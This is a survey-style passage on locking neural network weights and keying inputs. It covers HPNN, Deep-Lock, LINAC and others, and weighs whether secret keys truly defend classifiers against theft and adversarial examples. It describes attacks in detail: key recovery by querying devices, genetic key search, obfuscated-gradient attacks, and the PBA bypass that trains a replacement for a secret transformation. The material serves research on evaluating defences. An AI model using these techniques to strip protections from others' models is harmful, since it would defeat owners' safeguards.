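Chakraborty and colleagues report that unauthorised use lowered accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17%, depending on the network and dataset. A ten-way classifier that started at around 90% accuracy would do little better than guessing after a drop of that size.

In 2024, Li and colleagues locked four networks with HPNN and got very different results. They assigned each key bit to a randomly chosen neuron, trained each network with its key in place, and averaged its accuracy over 16 random wrong keys. The table gives accuracy in percent.

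| Network and dataset | Correct key | Wrong key, 32 bits | 64 bits | 128 bits | 196 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 98.1 | 27.6 | 10.4 | 7.5 | – |
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.0 | 86.7 | 49.9 | 16.4 | – |
| 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | – | 95.2 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.9 | – | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

The lock works on the small network and is almost useless on the two large ones. A random wrong key has about half its bits wrong. In the small network, which has 320 hidden neurons, a wrong 128-bit key puts the wrong sign on about 64 of them, or a fifth. In the ResNet, a wrong 196-bit key puts the wrong sign on about 98, but the network has so many others that the errors have little effect. Chakraborty and colleagues' larger drops presumably come from locks that covered more of the network, or from networks that were easier to disrupt.

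Language models are even harder to lock this way. *LLA* applied HPNN to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found that wrong keys reduced performance only slightly in most settings. The paper attributes this to redundancy, citing a finding that removing a quarter of the layers of Meta's Llama2-13B does little harm. *LLA*'s own lock instead shuffles a few unusually influential neurons.

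A thief who runs the ResNet with a wrong key and gets 94.9% accuracy has a nearly perfect copy of the model. They probably also have nearly perfect gradients, for the same reason that bit flipping failed with large blocks. High wrong-key accuracy therefore undermines both purposes of a weight lock.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) distinguishes hard locks, which stop a model from running on the wrong device, from soft locks, which are designed only to make it less accurate or slower there. A soft lock may make a stolen model unsaleable. But a model that is still right, say, 60% of the time has learned a good deal about its task, and an attacker can differentiate through it.

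The key also has to stay inside the hardware. HPNN's designers assume a trusted chip, while *RBNN* derives its key from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose tiny manufacturing variations give each device its own number. An attacker can still infer either kind of key. Li and colleagues recovered complete HPNN keys by querying a working device, and *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes how to recover a PUF-derived key layer by layer.

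### What fine-tuning tests measure

A thief who can't guess the key may try to repair the model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on whatever labelled data they have. Chakraborty and colleagues claim that HPNN resists this. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) disputes the claim, citing figures in which HPNN models reached 82.43% and 78.53% accuracy after fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data.

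The two claims are compatible because a tenth of the training data is useful even without the stolen weights. The fine-tuned network should therefore be compared with a new one trained from scratch on the same data. If the new network also reaches about 80%, the thief gained nothing from the locked file, but if it reaches only 60%, the file leaked a lot. According to Li and colleagues, HPNN's designers showed that fine-tuning from a random wrong key takes more computation than training from scratch. This supports using the lock to protect property, at least against thieves who have enough data to train from scratch.

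Locking the weights does less for robustness than it does against piracy. A pirated copy has to be nearly as good as the original to compete with it, but an attacker can use a worse copy to craft adversarial examples, as long as those examples also fool the original. A copy with 80% accuracy may be good enough for that.

### Deep-Lock and NN-Lock: encrypting every weight

Alam and colleagues took a more cryptographic approach, encrypting each weight of a finished model separately without changing the model's structure or training. Their scheme borrows two components from ordinary ciphers. The first is a substitution box, or S-box, a fixed table that replaces each short string of bits with another, following no simple formula. The second is a key schedule, a procedure that expands one master key into a long series of keys for the individual weights.

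A simplified version with one-byte weights shows what the S-box contributes. To recover a weight, the device flips the bits of the stored byte wherever the key has a 1, then looks up the result in the S-box. Suppose the stored byte is 12, or 1100 in binary, and the key for this weight is 0101. Flipping the second and fourth bits gives 1001, which is 9. In the S-box of AES, the most widely used cipher, entry 9 is 1, so the weight is 1. A thief whose key is wrong only in the last bit, 0100, gets 1000, which is 8. Entry 8 is 48, so one wrong bit in the key changes the recovered weight from 1 to 48 on a scale from 0 to 255.

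The key schedule should do something similar for the key as a whole. If it mixes well, changing one bit of the master key changes the keys of many weights, and an almost correct master key produces a network no better than a random key would. An attacker then cannot tell when a guess is close. HPNN lacks this protection because each bit of its key affects one neuron, so a key with 90% of its bits correct leaves 90% of the protected neurons working.

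The results fit this account. *Deep-Lock* reports accuracy at the level of random guessing for 100 wrong keys. Accuracy stayed there after fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data, whereas HPNN models had recovered to around 80%.

The second result, random accuracy after fine-tuning, is stronger than it needs to be and a little misleading. A thief with a tenth of the training data could delete the encrypted weights, train from random ones, and do considerably better than guessing. The encrypted weights are therefore a worse starting point than random weights. This is ideal for the owner, because the stolen file is worthless. But the thief can still train a usable model with that data, so the result reflects a poor choice of attack and understates what the thief can achieve.

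The test also doesn't cover attacks made while the model is running. With the correct key, Deep-Lock recovers the original weights, and if a program writes them to ordinary memory, an attacker who can read that memory has the unprotected model. Encrypted storage has the same weakness. Deep-Lock encrypts each weight separately, so a chip could avoid this problem by decrypting each weight just before using it and never storing the plain model. HPNN avoids it by never restoring an ordinary set of weights and only changing signs as the chip computes.

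*NN-Lock* (2022), an extended version of the work by the same group, also protects the parameters with cryptographic components. It introduced a genetic attack that later researchers use as a benchmark. The attack scores a population of candidate keys and breeds new candidates from the best, which makes it a useful test of whether partly correct keys can be detected. Li and colleagues report that it reached only low accuracy on networks locked with HPNN, but that their own attack, which uses the structure of the network, recovered the keys completely.

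### Newer locks

Later designers have mostly tried to reduce the overhead of locks or make them easier to use. Wang and colleagues object that earlier schemes treat the locked weights as fixed, so a legitimate customer who fine-tunes the model for a new task shifts the weights and degrades the lock. Their scheme, ADALOC, uses a selected set of the model's most influential weights as the key. The protected hardware stores these weights, and authorised updates change only them. Without the key, the model's accuracy is close to random.

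*CHIP* (2025) replaces some of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its hidden values, with "passport layers" that work only with a registered user's digital passport. The owner can produce a separately locked copy for each customer by fine-tuning a few small layers. This helps with shared keys, since a leaked passport opens only one customer's copy. *EdgePro Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* uses values that certain neurons must take as "passwords", and reports less than 1% loss of accuracy for authorised users.

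Some recent work offers proofs as well as experiments. *Amulet* (2025) disguises the weights so that a fast, unprotected processor can run the model, and uses trusted memory only before and after each inference. The paper proves that the disguised model reveals no information about the original weights, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. This is the strongest kind of guarantee available for a file, but it doesn't cover the outputs, which the device must still return correctly to its user. *MirageNet* (2026) accounts for this by assuming an attacker who first tries to undo the disguise and then trains a copy on observed pairs of inputs and outputs.

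Other designers claim less. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts part of a large model along with its adapters, the small add-ons that fit the model to a particular task. It aims to resist, in practice, attackers who try to restore the missing weights mathematically or by limited fine-tuning, but it offers no formal guarantee. It does not cover leaked keys or physical side channels.

Weaknesses in earlier schemes are good reason to want a locking scheme either proved secure or tested by a determined attack. Wang (2024), in *CoreLocker*, notes that attackers can detect and remove the keys of several earlier schemes by looking for unusual values, by pruning (deleting neurons or weights that contribute little) or by fine-tuning. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* calls existing ways of disguising weights "largely ad-hoc". Its attack, Collapse, works because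 the operations in common use, in any combination, can't effectively hide the directions of a weight matrix's columns.

Adding a key to an obfuscated model doesn't necessarily hide its weights any better. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* reports that a tool that inspects the program as it runs extracted 48.9% of the weights protected by KeyObf, and that binding the weights to a key did not change this figure. The key does make it harder to rebuild a working model from the extracted weights.

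### What the designers tested

The claim that a lock reduces attackers to queries needs several tests. Wrong-key accuracy shows whether the stolen file works as it is. Fine-tuning shows whether a thief can repair it, and key search shows whether they can find a good enough key. Oracle queries show what an attacker can learn from a working device. Adversarial examples against the correctly keyed model show how fragile it is once an attacker can reach it.

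The table lists the tests found in papers on eight schemes. "None" means the paper has no such test, and a dash means it is unclear whether the paper has one.

| Scheme | Wrong-key accuracy | Fine-tuning | Key search | Oracle queries | Adversarial examples with the correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPNN, Chakraborty and colleagues | Tested | Tested | – | – | – |
| *Deep-Lock* | Tested with 100 keys | Tested with 10% of the data | – | None | None |
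| *NN-Lock* | – | – | Genetic search | – | – |
| *EdgePro* | – | Tested | – | – | – |
| LLA, Li and colleagues | Tested with 10 keys per setting | Argued, not tested | Genetic and gradient search | Tested | None |
| ADALOC, Wang and colleagues | Tested | – | – | – | – |
| *LoREnc* | – | Named as a threat | – | – | – |
| KeyObf (2026) | Program refuses to run; bypass tested | – | – | – | – |

*LLA* has the broadest set of tests here, including key searches with and without a working device. It argues, but does not test, that fine-tuning would fail because training with a wrong key can take more work than starting again. It also lists white-box attacks among those the lock should prevent, but reports no experiments with adversarial inputs. In their 2024 attack on HPNN, Li and colleagues measure the recovered model's accuracy, the share of the key recovered, and the time and queries needed,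 but they do not test whether adversarial examples prepared on the recovered model fool the original.

A designer could fairly object that the last column tests the wrong thing. Deep-Lock restores the original weights exactly, so the unlocked model is as robust as the original, and existing research shows how easy ordinary networks are to fool. Designers claim that locking makes attacks harder, and testing that claim requires a different experiment. It would give one attacker the locked file and a working device, give another only the device, and count the queries each needs to fool the model at the same $\varepsilon$. If the counts are equal, the lock has limited the first attacker to querying the device. If the first attacker needs far fewer, the file still leaks useful information, even if the model's accuracy under a wrong key is no better than chance. Neither *Deep-Lock* nor *LLA* reports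 this comparison.

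## The case that a key hides a weakness without removing it

The main objection to keyed models as a defence, whether they use input keys or weight locks, is that secrecy doesn't remove the unlocked model's adversarial examples. With the correct key, $f(\cdot,k^*)$ is an ordinary classifier, and keeping the key secret can't reduce the number of changes that fool it or make those changes larger. This would be true even if the lock limited attackers to plain queries.

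Pixel shuffling and bit flipping don't change the L-infinity or L2 distance between two pictures, so a key that controls them hides the network's weakness without removing it. If a change of 3/255 to the scrambled picture fools the network, someone with the key can unscramble that change and fool the whole model with a change of 3/255 to the original. Encryption doesn't preserve distances, so two nearly identical pictures may give the network very different inputs, and this may bring some errors closer to the original picture.

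No input key helps against large changes. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 128/255, they can turn every picture into the same flat grey one, without the key or the weights. The classifier has to give that picture a single label, so on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, it is right at most 10% of the time. A key can therefore only help at smaller limits, where the attacker has to choose the direction of the change.

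Rusu and colleagues trained a bypass that reduced the accuracy of a shuffling model to 0% without the key, which suggests that training on scrambled pictures does not make a network more robust.

### Obfuscated gradients

Defences that hid their weaknesses in other ways have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist attackers who know the whole model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that the original papers had set for the attacker.

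They describe three ways in which a defence can spoil gradients, and an attack for each:

- *Shattered gradients* come from a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. BPDA replaces the step with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from a fresh random choice for every input. The attacker averages the gradient over many such choices.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from a very long chain of computations. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables, so that they no longer have to differentiate through the chain.

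One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. An attack that the defence's designers built for this encoding left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps of the encoding with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. A version that added adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone.

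Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack, over a larger set of random choices, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero with an attack that averaged over those choices. The attacker didn't have to try every combination, so the designers had made much the same mistake as someone who relies on the number of possible keys.

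These attacks don't carry over directly to keyed models. The attackers in the study could run each defence forwards and knew everything except the random choices made for each input. When Athalye and colleagues approximated the defences in the forward direction as well, the attack was useless against one and many times less effective against another. They also concede in a footnote that rebuilding pictures from clean patches may be a stronger defence if the attacker doesn't know the exact process. A designer of input keys could fairly cite both points in support of keeping part of the defence secret.

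Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

1. An attack with a single step works better than one with many.
2. An attack with less access works better than one with full access.
3. An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

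The second sign appears in AprilPyone and Kiya's results for $4 \times 4$ blocks. Against both shuffling and encryption, the transfer attack succeeded more often than PGD with a guessed key, although it used none of the target's weights. All these rates are low, but the PGD figures don't measure how close the nearest errors are. AprilPyone and Kiya could reply that a wrong key is supposed to give misleading gradients, and the warning signs can't distinguish a well-kept secret from a badly designed attack. A defence can also obfuscate gradients without showing any of the five signs, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating them as a sufficient test.

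A more informative test for a keyed model is to repeat the attack with the correct key. If the model stays accurate, it is robust even without secrecy. If its accuracy falls to zero, all of the protection came from secrecy, and the designer has to show that an attacker can't get the key, a good substitute for it, or enough answers from a working copy of the model. Athalye and colleagues say that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. AprilPyone and Kiya let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm, but don't allow queries under the correct key.

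### A linear example

A classifier simple enough to solve by hand shows what the key does and doesn't change. Let

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot Px+b),$$

where $P$ is a secret permutation of the pixel values and $w$ holds the weights. The sign of the score $w\cdot Px+b$ decides between two classes. Because $P$ only reorders values, $w\cdot Px$ equals $(P^{\top}w)\cdot x$, and a change $d$ to the picture moves the score by $(P^{\top}w)\cdot d$. If no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest possible movement is

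$$\max_{\|d\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\,(P^{\top}w)\cdot d=\varepsilon\,\|P^{\top}w\|_1=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1.$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which doesn't depend on their order. The attacker gets this movement by changing every value by the full $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, or the reverse to lower the score. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is therefore

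$$\varepsilon_{\min}=\frac{|w\cdot Px+b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

The same formula holds for every $P$. If the owner chooses another permutation and retrains, a linear classifier learns the same weights in a new order, and every picture keeps the same score and distance from the boundary.

Now take one $4 \times 4$ colour block, with 48 values, and suppose that 24 of the weights are $+1$ and 24 are $-1$. An attacker with the key can move the score by $48\varepsilon$. An attacker who guesses a permutation will push some values the right way and others the wrong way. If $m$ of the 24 values that they take to be positive really are positive, they have 24 positive and 24 negative guesses with $2m$ right and $48-2m$ wrong in total, and the score moves by $(4m-48)\varepsilon$. For a random guess $m$ is 12 on average, which gives no movement at all. The standard deviation of the movement is

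$$\frac{48}{\sqrt{47}}\,\varepsilon\approx 7\varepsilon.$$

About 23% of random guesses leave the score unchanged, and the rest are equally likely to help the attacker or the classifier.

Suppose the score is 190, with pixels measured in steps from 0 to 255. The attacker with the key must change each pixel by four steps, since $4\times48=192$. The attacker with a typical guess needs about 27 steps, and succeeds only if the guess points in the right direction. An evaluation that tried only guessed keys would make this classifier look almost seven times as robust as it is.

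The example also shows why the huge number of keys is misleading. At the usual limit of eight steps, the attacker only needs a guess with at least 36 of the 48 signs right, and about one random guess in 1,600 is that good. Someone who could check guesses on a working copy would soon succeed without knowing the key.

For a block of $n$ values whose weights are equal in size, half of them positive and half negative, an attacker with the key has an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$. This is about 3.3 for a $2\times2$ colour block and 55 for a shuffle of a whole CIFAR-10 picture, so a larger shuffle should hide the direction better. In the experiments, PGD succeeded less often against shuffling in $4\times4$ blocks than in $2\times2$ blocks, as expected, but blocks larger than $4\times4$ brought no further gain.

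An attacker with training data can attack the model without guessing $P$. The complete function, $(P^{\top}w)\cdot x+b$, is an ordinary linear classifier of the unscrambled picture. If the training problem has a single best solution, as logistic regression does with a penalty on the squared weights, the attacker can train on the same pictures without scrambling them and obtain exactly $P^{\top}w$. This vector gives the right direction for every attack.

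Convolutional networks are different because the arrangement of pixels affects what they learn. That is probably why adversarial examples rarely transferred between models with different keys in AprilPyone and Kiya's tests. If so, the protection depends more on how the key changes training than on the number of possible keys.

### Can the right direction be hard to find?

Designers can reply that distance doesn't matter if nobody can find the direction, and that ciphers rely on the same kind of difficulty.

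Athalye and colleagues would not accept every version of this reply. They say that if two defences are otherwise equally robust, one is not more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Cryptographers want the attacker's work to grow so quickly with the length of the key that an attack soon becomes infeasible. They usually support a claim of such security with a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem experts believe is hard.

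*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, gives such a proof for a specially constructed task. It defines security as a game between a defender, who trains a classifier, and an attacker, who receives a test input with its label. The attacker may query the classifier and draw more examples. The attacker wins if changing at most a set number of positions in the input makes the classifier give a wrong label without rejecting the input.

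Their construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a private signing key can attach a short string to a message, and anyone can check that string with a public verification key. Without the signing key, producing a valid signature for a new message is infeasible. The construction has five steps:

1. Take any classification task and any classifier $h$ for it, however easy $h$ is to fool.
2. For each input $x$, generate a fresh pair of keys and sign $x$ to get a signature $\sigma$.
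3. Write the verification key in an error-correcting code, from which a reader can recover it even if a fixed fraction of the positions are wrong.
4. Give the classifier $x$, $\sigma$ and the encoded verification key together as one input.
5. Let the classifier recover the verification key and check the signature. It returns $h(x)$ if the signature is valid and rejects the input if not.

An attacker who alters $x$ needs a new signature, which they can't forge. They also can't swap in their own verification key and sign the altered $x$ themselves, because that would require changing more positions of the code than the limit allows. If they alter only the signature, $x$ is unchanged, so at worst the classifier rejects the input.

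The theorem compares this attacker with one who has unlimited computing power. Suppose that five altered bits are enough to fool $h$, signatures are 400 bits long and the code can correct 10,000 errors. The unlimited attacker can alter the five bits and search for a matching signature, so adversarial examples exist within 405 changes of the input. An efficient attacker has no feasible way to find them and, even with 10,000 changes, can't do better than the ordinary error rate of $h$, apart from a negligible chance.

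This is the result designers of input keys would like to have. It holds even against an attacker who can query the classifier. It depends on the assumption that there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, called one-way functions, and that they exist in a form strong enough to allow very short signatures. Most cryptography needs a similar assumption.

In the signature construction, whoever produces the input uses the signing key. The classifier contains no secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading its code. An input key, however, belongs to the classifier. The classifier applies it to every picture it receives, including altered ones, so the key does not certify that a picture is genuine.

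Ordinary pictures don't have a trustworthy signature either. A camera could sign each photograph, but it would also sign a photograph of a road sign that someone has put a sticker on. If users upload their own pictures, there is no trusted party to sign the originals. Requiring a valid signature would also make the classifier reject images with harmless changes, such as recompression. The theorem measures distance by counting altered positions, whereas attacks on images usually alter nearly every pixel slightly.

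Garg and colleagues also give a version for systems that must always return a label, such as a car reading a traffic sign. In this version, the label indicates whether the input contains a valid signature. Inputs labelled 1 contain many copies of a valid signature, and inputs labelled 0 contain many copies of an invalid string. An attacker would have to forge a signature to change a 0 to a 1, or spoil every copy to change a 1 to a 0. This works, but it no longer protects a classifier for some other task.

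They also prove a converse. Suppose that unlimited attackers can fool a classifier noticeably more often than efficient ones can, on a task whose examples are easy to generate. One can then write "this input is close to $x$ and gets the wrong label" as a logical formula. Finding an adversarial example means finding values that make the formula true, so the classifier can be used to generate formulas that have solutions no efficient algorithm can find. Any unconditional proof that an image classifier has this kind of protection would therefore settle a major question in complexity theory. It isn't reasonable to expect such a proof from designers, but they could offer a reduction from a standard cryptographic problem. AprilPyone and Kiya instead offer a count of the possible keys and the results of the attacks they tried.

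Computational hardness can also help the attacker. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) study attacks computed without seeing the defender's model. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a single attack that fools all sufficiently small defenders or a defence that withstands all sufficiently small attackers, where "sufficiently small" means having less than roughly the square root of the other side's computing resources. Where such an attack exists, a secret key can't protect any defender within that limit, because the attack doesn't depend on the defender's model.

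In one example, each input contains a public key, a label in plain text and the same label encrypted. The attacker replaces the plain label with a random one. The encrypted label is still correct, but no efficient defender can decrypt it or detect the mismatch. The theorem lets the attacker submit any input, so it doesn't show how well a key can protect against small changes to an image.

### A detector with secret bits

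Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) combine a secret with a mathematical guarantee in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. They leave the classifier as it is and add a detector that flags suspicious pictures. The detector multiplies each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by $10^k$ and drops the fraction. It then rounds to the nearest prime below or above, depending on a secret bit for that position. With $k=2$, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, then either 37 or 41, which gives 0.37 or 0.41.

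The detector finds the picture's nearest neighbours twice, once among the classifier's internal representations and once among pictures rounded to primes. An adversarial change should move the picture towards a wrong class in the first space and have much less effect in the second. The detector compares the two neighbourhoods using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one set of points match those within another. It then passes six measures of mismatch to a small classifier, which labels the picture clean or adversarial.

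The central theorem is that, with high probability, the mismatch for an adversarial picture differs from that for a clean one by at least a margin $\tau$. The margin grows with the number of pixels and with $\varepsilon^2$, but a term for the spread of clean pictures in the second space reduces it. The result depends on assumptions about how the classifier responds to small changes, and $\tau$ can be zero, in which case the theorem does not guarantee any difference. The probability is over random perturbations as well as random pictures, whereas a real attacker chooses the perturbation.

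The guarantee doesn't rely on secrecy. Kaul and colleagues show that rounding removes a small enough change, and that some larger change within the limit will alter the result, whatever the secret bit is. They also extend their bounds on the second space to any fixed set of bits.

The secret may provide very little protection in practice. At $k=4$, a resolution for which the paper gives sample figures, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so the secret bit changes a pixel by at most 0.0036. This is less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit pixel (1/255, or about 0.0039), so an attacker who knows none of the bits still knows every rounded value to within one step. Rounding at that resolution also does not erase even a one-step change to a stored pixel.

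On CIFAR-10, the detector correctly classified more than 95% of inputs as clean or adversarial for 12 of 13 standard attacks, and 85.7% for the other, Gaussian blur. Kaul and colleagues then tested adaptive attackers who knew everything except the bits. These attackers drew many possible sets of bits and used PGD to cause a wrong label while keeping the image's features close, on average over the draws, to those of the original. Detection accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% across three datasets of small images. If half of the inputs were clean and nearly all of those were classified correctly, an accuracy of 84% would mean that the detector missed about three in ten adversarial images.

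A better attack might do more damage. The adaptive attackers try to change the picture's label while preserving its internal representation, but these aims conflict because the classifier computes the label from that representation. An attacker could instead make the picture resemble a clean member of the wrong class in both spaces. Athalye and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier detector that also examined a picture's neighbours. It missed adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, even when the attacker had ignored the detector.

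The attacker also lacks the bits in both adaptive attacks, so the 84–90% result doesn't show how much the detector depends on their secrecy. Running the same attacks with the bits revealed would measure this directly. If the result barely changed, the detector's performance would come from the geometry, and its owner could publish the bits.

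## Attacks by someone who has the weights but not the key

AprilPyone and Kiya's attackers all kept the secret transformation and changed only the key. An attacker with the weights and ordinary training data can instead drop the transformation and train a replacement.

### Training a replacement for the secret step

Rusu and colleagues call this attack Parametric Bypass Approximation, or PBA. In a model with an input key, $f(x,k)=h(g(x,k))$, the attacker has the network $h$ but cannot compute the secret transformation $g$. The attack has four steps:

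1. Freeze every weight of the stolen network $h$.
2. Put a small trainable network $r_\psi$ in the place of $g$. It takes an ordinary picture and returns an array of the shape that $h$ expects.
3. Train $r_\psi$, and nothing else, until the combined model classifies labelled pictures well.
4. Run PGD or another attack on the combined model, and send the resulting pictures to the real one.

The third step solves

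$$\psi^*=\arg\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L\big(h(r_\psi(x)),y\big)\big],$$

where the average is over labelled training pictures and $L$ is the classification loss. Neither $g$ nor $k$ appears in the formula, so the attacker doesn't need the key. No output of the correctly keyed model appears in it either, so they don't need any queries. The information about the key comes from $h$ itself. The owner trained that network on pictures transformed in one particular way, and a replacement that feeds it something very different will get a high loss.

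Unlike BPDA, PBA never runs the real secret step. Athalye and colleagues had little success when they approximated defences on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, but PBA fits its approximation to the stolen network. PBA needs only the labels to do this, although Taran and colleagues had assumed that training a substitute would require the secret step's output.

The linear classifier from the previous section, $\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot Px+b)$, shows why the attacker doesn't have to find the key. Suppose they freeze $w$ and $b$ and train a matrix $R$ in place of the secret permutation $P$. The score becomes

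$$w\cdot Rx+b=(R^{\top}w)\cdot x+b,$$

so any $R$ with $R^{\top}w=P^{\top}w$ gives the correct score for every picture. For a block with 24 weights of $+1$ and 24 of $-1$, about $4\times10^{47}$ different shuffles meet this condition, as do infinitely many matrices that aren't shuffles at all. Training is also easier than searching for a key. A key search has to jump from one shuffle to another, whereas gradient descent can pass through mixtures of shuffles and adjust all the entries of $R$ at once.

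Rusu and colleagues attacked pixel shuffling in $4\times4$ blocks with a single linear layer that initially leaves the picture unchanged. If every block shares the same layer, it has $48\times48=2{,}304$ adjustable numbers, and one setting of them is exactly the owner's shuffle. The team trained their own classifier with this defence, and it scored about 97% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. They then trained the linear layer to replace the shuffle, using 300 passes through the training set. Robust accuracy fell to 0% under both the L-infinity limit of 8/255 and the L2 limit of 0.5. AprilPyone and Kiya's key search had succeeded on less than 4% of pictures against the same transformation.

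Weaker attacks would not have exposed most of this vulnerability. Rusu and colleagues also transferred adversarial examples from classifiers unrelated to the defence. The strongest of these attacks under the L2 limit left 69% robust accuracy, and the strongest under L-infinity left 21.17%, so shuffling was already vulnerable under L-infinity without the stolen weights.

The attack used all 50,000 labelled images in the CIFAR-10 training set, much more data than designers of keyed models usually assume a thief has. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) assumes a small subset of the training data. In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020), the thief picks a new key and fine-tunes a shuffling model for it. With 1,000 images, this reached 45.46% accuracy at $M=4$, compared with 92.26% for the correct key. PBA may need far fewer than 50,000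 labels, since it keeps everything the stolen network has learned and fits only a small front end. Rusu and colleagues do not report how its success depends on the amount of data, which would be useful to know for any owner whose training data is private.

Stolen weights are useful for fooling the owner's copy of the model, even to a thief who has all the training data and could train a working classifier without them. Adversarial examples from an ordinary classifier trained on the same task left the shuffling model with 60.65% robust accuracy under L-infinity and 90.41% under L2, while PBA reduced both to zero.

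### LINAC, a transformation that is harder to replace

Rusu and colleagues also designed a keyed transformation of their own, Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC). It uses implicit neural representations. Each of these is a small network that stores a single picture: given the coordinates of a pixel, it returns that pixel's colour. LINAC transforms a picture as follows:

1. Seed a random-number generator with the key, a 64-bit integer.
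2. Use the generator to draw starting weights for a small network with five hidden layers of 256 units.
3. Train this network to reproduce the picture, 32 pixels at a time, for ten passes. The generator also sets the order of the pixels.
4. For each pixel, discard the colour that the network returns and keep the 256 values in its middle layer.

The classifier then receives a $32\times32$ grid with 256 values at each position instead of three. Training stops after 320 steps, before the small network can reproduce the picture accurately, so some fine detail is lost. The training also makes LINAC slow. Transforming a CIFAR-10 picture takes about as much computation as classifying it with the large network that Rusu and colleagues used, and they left larger pictures to future work.

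The defended classifier scored 93.08% on clean pictures. To see whether an attacker could guess the key, Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys and measured the classifier's accuracy with each key on 100 test pictures. The average accuracy was about 30%, and the best was 57%.

Even the 57% figure probably overstates the best key's accuracy. With only 100 pictures per key, the standard error at 30% accuracy is about 4.6 points. If all wrong keys were equally bad, the best of 100,000 such estimates could still reach about 50% by chance. Guessing is also a poor strategy because there are $2^{64}$ keys, about $1.8\times10^{19}$. A good random-number generator produces unrelated numbers from neighbouring seeds, so an attacker can't improve a LINAC key piece by piece, the way AprilPyone and Kiya's search did with bit-flipping keys.

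With wrong keys, LINAC averages 30% accuracy, which is three times what random guessing would give and higher than the 12–20% typical of block-wise models. LINAC is less secure by that measure, yet it resisted the bypass much better. Wrong-key accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attacker can replace the transformation.

### Attacks on LINAC

Rusu and colleagues ran all their attacks on LINAC without the correct key and without querying the defended classifier. For each attack, they prepared adversarial examples on another model and sent them to the target. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, for LINAC and for shuffling. A picture counts as robust only if the target labelled it correctly before the attack and after all four attack methods: PGD, a version of PGD that aims at each wrong class in turn, the Square Attack and AutoAttack.

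| Model used to prepare the attack | Shuffling, L-infinity | Shuffling, L2 | LINAC, L-infinity | LINAC, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 60.65 | 90.41 | 81.91 | 86.06 |
| Classifier adversarially trained for L-infinity | 30.61 | 85.29 | 54.97 | 79.42 |
| Classifier adversarially trained for L2 | 21.17 | 69.00 | 39.20 | 71.92 |
| Ten LINAC models with the attacker's keys | – | – | 75.64 | 83.48 |
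| Ten models trained on reconstructed pictures | – | – | 51.17 | 71.89 |
| All 23 of these models | – | – | 37.04 | 68.41 |
| Bypass (PBA) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.32 | 61.23 |

Imitating LINAC with guessed keys produced a weak attack. Rusu and colleagues took the ten best keys from their guessing experiment and trained a new LINAC classifier with each. Attacks using all ten as surrogates left the defended model with 75.64% robust accuracy under L-infinity, while attacks using a single adversarially trained classifier, built without LINAC, left it with 39.20%. A designer who tests only surrogates with guessed keys will therefore overestimate robustness. Adversarial training removes a network's sensitivity to many small, arbitrary changes, so the changes that still fool it may be ones that affect most classifiers.

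The reconstruction attack modifies LINAC to output the colours from the small network's last layer instead of the values in its middle layer, which produces a slightly blurred copy of the picture. BPDA works well on classifiers trained on such copies, and some of the resulting adversarial examples also fool the real model. Attacks using one such classifier left the real model with between 62% and 65% robust accuracy under L-infinity, and attacks using ten together left it with 51.17%.

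Rusu and colleagues built the bypass by replacing all of LINAC with one convolutional layer, which has 7,168 parameters and computes 256 values for each pixel from that pixel and its eight neighbours. They trained it for 100 passes through the training set. The bypass was slightly more effective than the other 23 models combined under L-infinity, and seven points more effective under L2. It also took much less computation than the combined attack, which needed about a hundred times as much as a standard evaluation.

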